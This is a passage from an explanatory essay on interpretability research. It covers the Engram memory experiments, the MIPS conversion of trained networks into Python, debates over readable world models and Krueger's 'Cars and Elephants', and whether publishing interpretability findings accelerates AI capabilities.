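Training sets the vectors in the tables. To test the design fairly, Cheng and colleagues took a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters and replaced 5.7 billion parameters of its experts with a memory of the same size. Both versions used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same text.

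| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Engram's memory helped least on simple factual questions. Cheng and colleagues think it frees the early layers for other work. They also found that the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most like those at about layer 12 of the other model, which fits this explanation.

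They also switched off the memory after training. The model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 93% on a test of reading comprehension. They conclude that the memory is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. This may be too strong, because a model that has always had the memory never learned to recognise names without it. The later layers might still hold facts about Diana but no longer receive a vector that identifies her. The tiny gain on PopQA fits this explanation better.

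Cheng and colleagues give the experiment on Diana as a reason for their design, and mention the key-value view of MLP layers only as related research. That view may still have influenced them, since one of the team, Damai Dai, had led the search for knowledge neurons. But the team settled most of the details by experiment. For example, they tried a single memory at each of 12 layers in a smaller model and found that layer 2 worked best. They also found that the memory should get about 20% to 25% of the parameters that a model stores but doesn't use for each token, and that giving it much more made the model worse.

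An engineer can calculate which rows Engram uses for "Princess of Wales", which is impossible with an ordinary MLP layer. But the numbers in those rows are no easier to interpret than other trained weights.

### From a network to a Python program

H3, Hyena and Engram are still trained networks. A more ambitious plan is to train a network, work out the method it learned, and write that method as an ordinary program.

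Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, works like this:

1. Train a network on a task, such as adding two binary numbers from right to left.
2. Find a way to represent the numbers it carries between steps as a few integers. For addition, one bit is enough: whether there is a carry.
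3. List how each state and input lead to the next state and the output. Addition has eight cases.
4. Search for a short formula that fits the list, and write it in Python.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4, which was trained on a huge amount of human-written code, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures don't show how MIPS would compare with current programming tools.

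For those 32 tasks, reading a trained network was enough to build a new system that could do the same job, without a human programmer supplying the algorithm. This is the most successful case of using what was read from one system to build another. But these were algorithmic tasks that a small network could learn, and the approach doesn't help where there is no short rule to find, as with the athletes and their sports.

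### A readable model of the world

In 2025 an AI safety researcher proposed something similar for knowledge of the whole world. An automated process, instead of a staff like Cyc's, would write a world model in a symbolic language. The model would store knowledge but have no goals of its own, and it would be structured clearly so that people could find the part they needed. Understanding it would be like learning a huge computer program and reading a textbook on new physics. If the model were good enough, people could use it to work out how to make powerful AI safe.

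The proposal's main argument is that people already have something like this. They can call to mind their concepts of cats, trees or grammar, examine them, and use them to solve new problems. They can do this with everything they consciously know, though not with every instinct.

One critic replied that science is readable because scientists have to explain their work to each other. The steps inside one person's mind, such as a sense of which experiment is worth trying, may not be readable. Clancey's experience with MYCIN supports this, since physicians often couldn't explain rules they followed successfully. The critic agreed that a readable world model would provide a lot of new knowledge, but doubted that it could compete with ordinary AI. His wild guess was that a readable model made from GPT-10 might be about as useful as GPT-6.

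Another critic cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors can't be simple. Suppose a short program p guesses the next bit of any sequence it is given. Someone can write a slightly longer program that runs p at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence is nearly as simple as p, but p gets every bit wrong. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain level of complexity must therefore be about as complex as the most complex of those sequences.

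The researcher answered that a long description can still be readable, just as people can look up a page of Wikipedia without memorising the whole site. This is a good reply to the theorem, which limits how short a predictor can be but not how well people can organise it. The reply doesn't show that a learning process can find such an organisation, or that judgements like a scientist's hunches would fit into it.

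### Cars and elephants

In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) argued that researchers who expect to understand trained networks completely should also be more hopeful about building understandable systems directly. He compared a system built from parts that people understand, perhaps with symbolic reasoning, to a car that doesn't run, and a trained network to an elephant that does. It is easier to repair a car with working parts than to make an elephant safe by altering it. He said only that building understandable systems directly might be the better approach and that people should take it seriously.

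John Wentworth, one of the commenters, thought Krueger was assuming too much about the car. In his view, AI researchers have something like the car in *The Flintstones*, which moves because people inside it are running, rather than a broken car. He thought they study the elephant to learn principles they would need for an engine. Krueger answered that interpretability would then have to teach people those principles, a harder task than finding out whether a model is lying.

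Neel Nanda, who led the study of athletes, thought people might one day trace any behaviour of an advanced system to a few understandable pieces but still be unable to decide which pieces a new system needs and how to connect them. He thought training might be a much easier way to arrive at a design. Krueger accepted that recognising a mechanism could be easier than designing it, but pointed out that a network's mechanisms aren't labelled, so finding them is also hard.

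The designs above give each of them some support. Fu and colleagues designed a layer around a mechanism that others had found in transformers, much as Wentworth hoped. But recall is one simple mechanism, and they still needed training to build everything around it. Lawrence Chan commented on Krueger's post that nobody had yet extracted from a large network an algorithm that would have been harder for people to write themselves.

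### Whether publishing speeds up AI

Some researchers worry that publishing findings about trained networks could help companies design more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. One argued that if people could rewrite a large language model as ordinary code, they could optimise each part separately, which would do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. For example, a network that has learned addition on a seven-hour clock uses hundreds of multiplications for something a processor can do in a few instructions. Others think arithmetic is an exception, because most thinking depends on a vast number of loose associations that no short algorithm can replace.

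In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls for much more of this research at Anthropic, which he heads, and at competing companies and universities. He describes a race between understanding AI and making it more capable, and thinks it would be unacceptable to deploy extremely powerful systems without knowing how they work. He also says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, particularly where customers need explanations for decisions. The research could therefore make AI both safer and more widely used.

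An interpretability researcher who shares some of the worry compares the field to quantum mechanics, which led to both lasers and atomic bombs. He thinks the risk is worth taking because people can't reliably make a system safe if it is much smarter than they are and they don't understand it. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case how to share research. If work could greatly advance AI, researchers would first share it with a few trusted people. They would publish the rest openly.

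H3 shows that the worry has some basis. Fu and colleagues used the research on induction heads within a year of its publication, and said so. The gains in these cases were modest, though, and we can't tell how much later the designs would have appeared without the findings, since associative recall and lookup memories were already known.

The findings that helped designers were about how transformers in general process text. None of them needed a list of what a particular model knows, so publishing such a list would probably do less to speed up AI development than explaining why a type of layer works.
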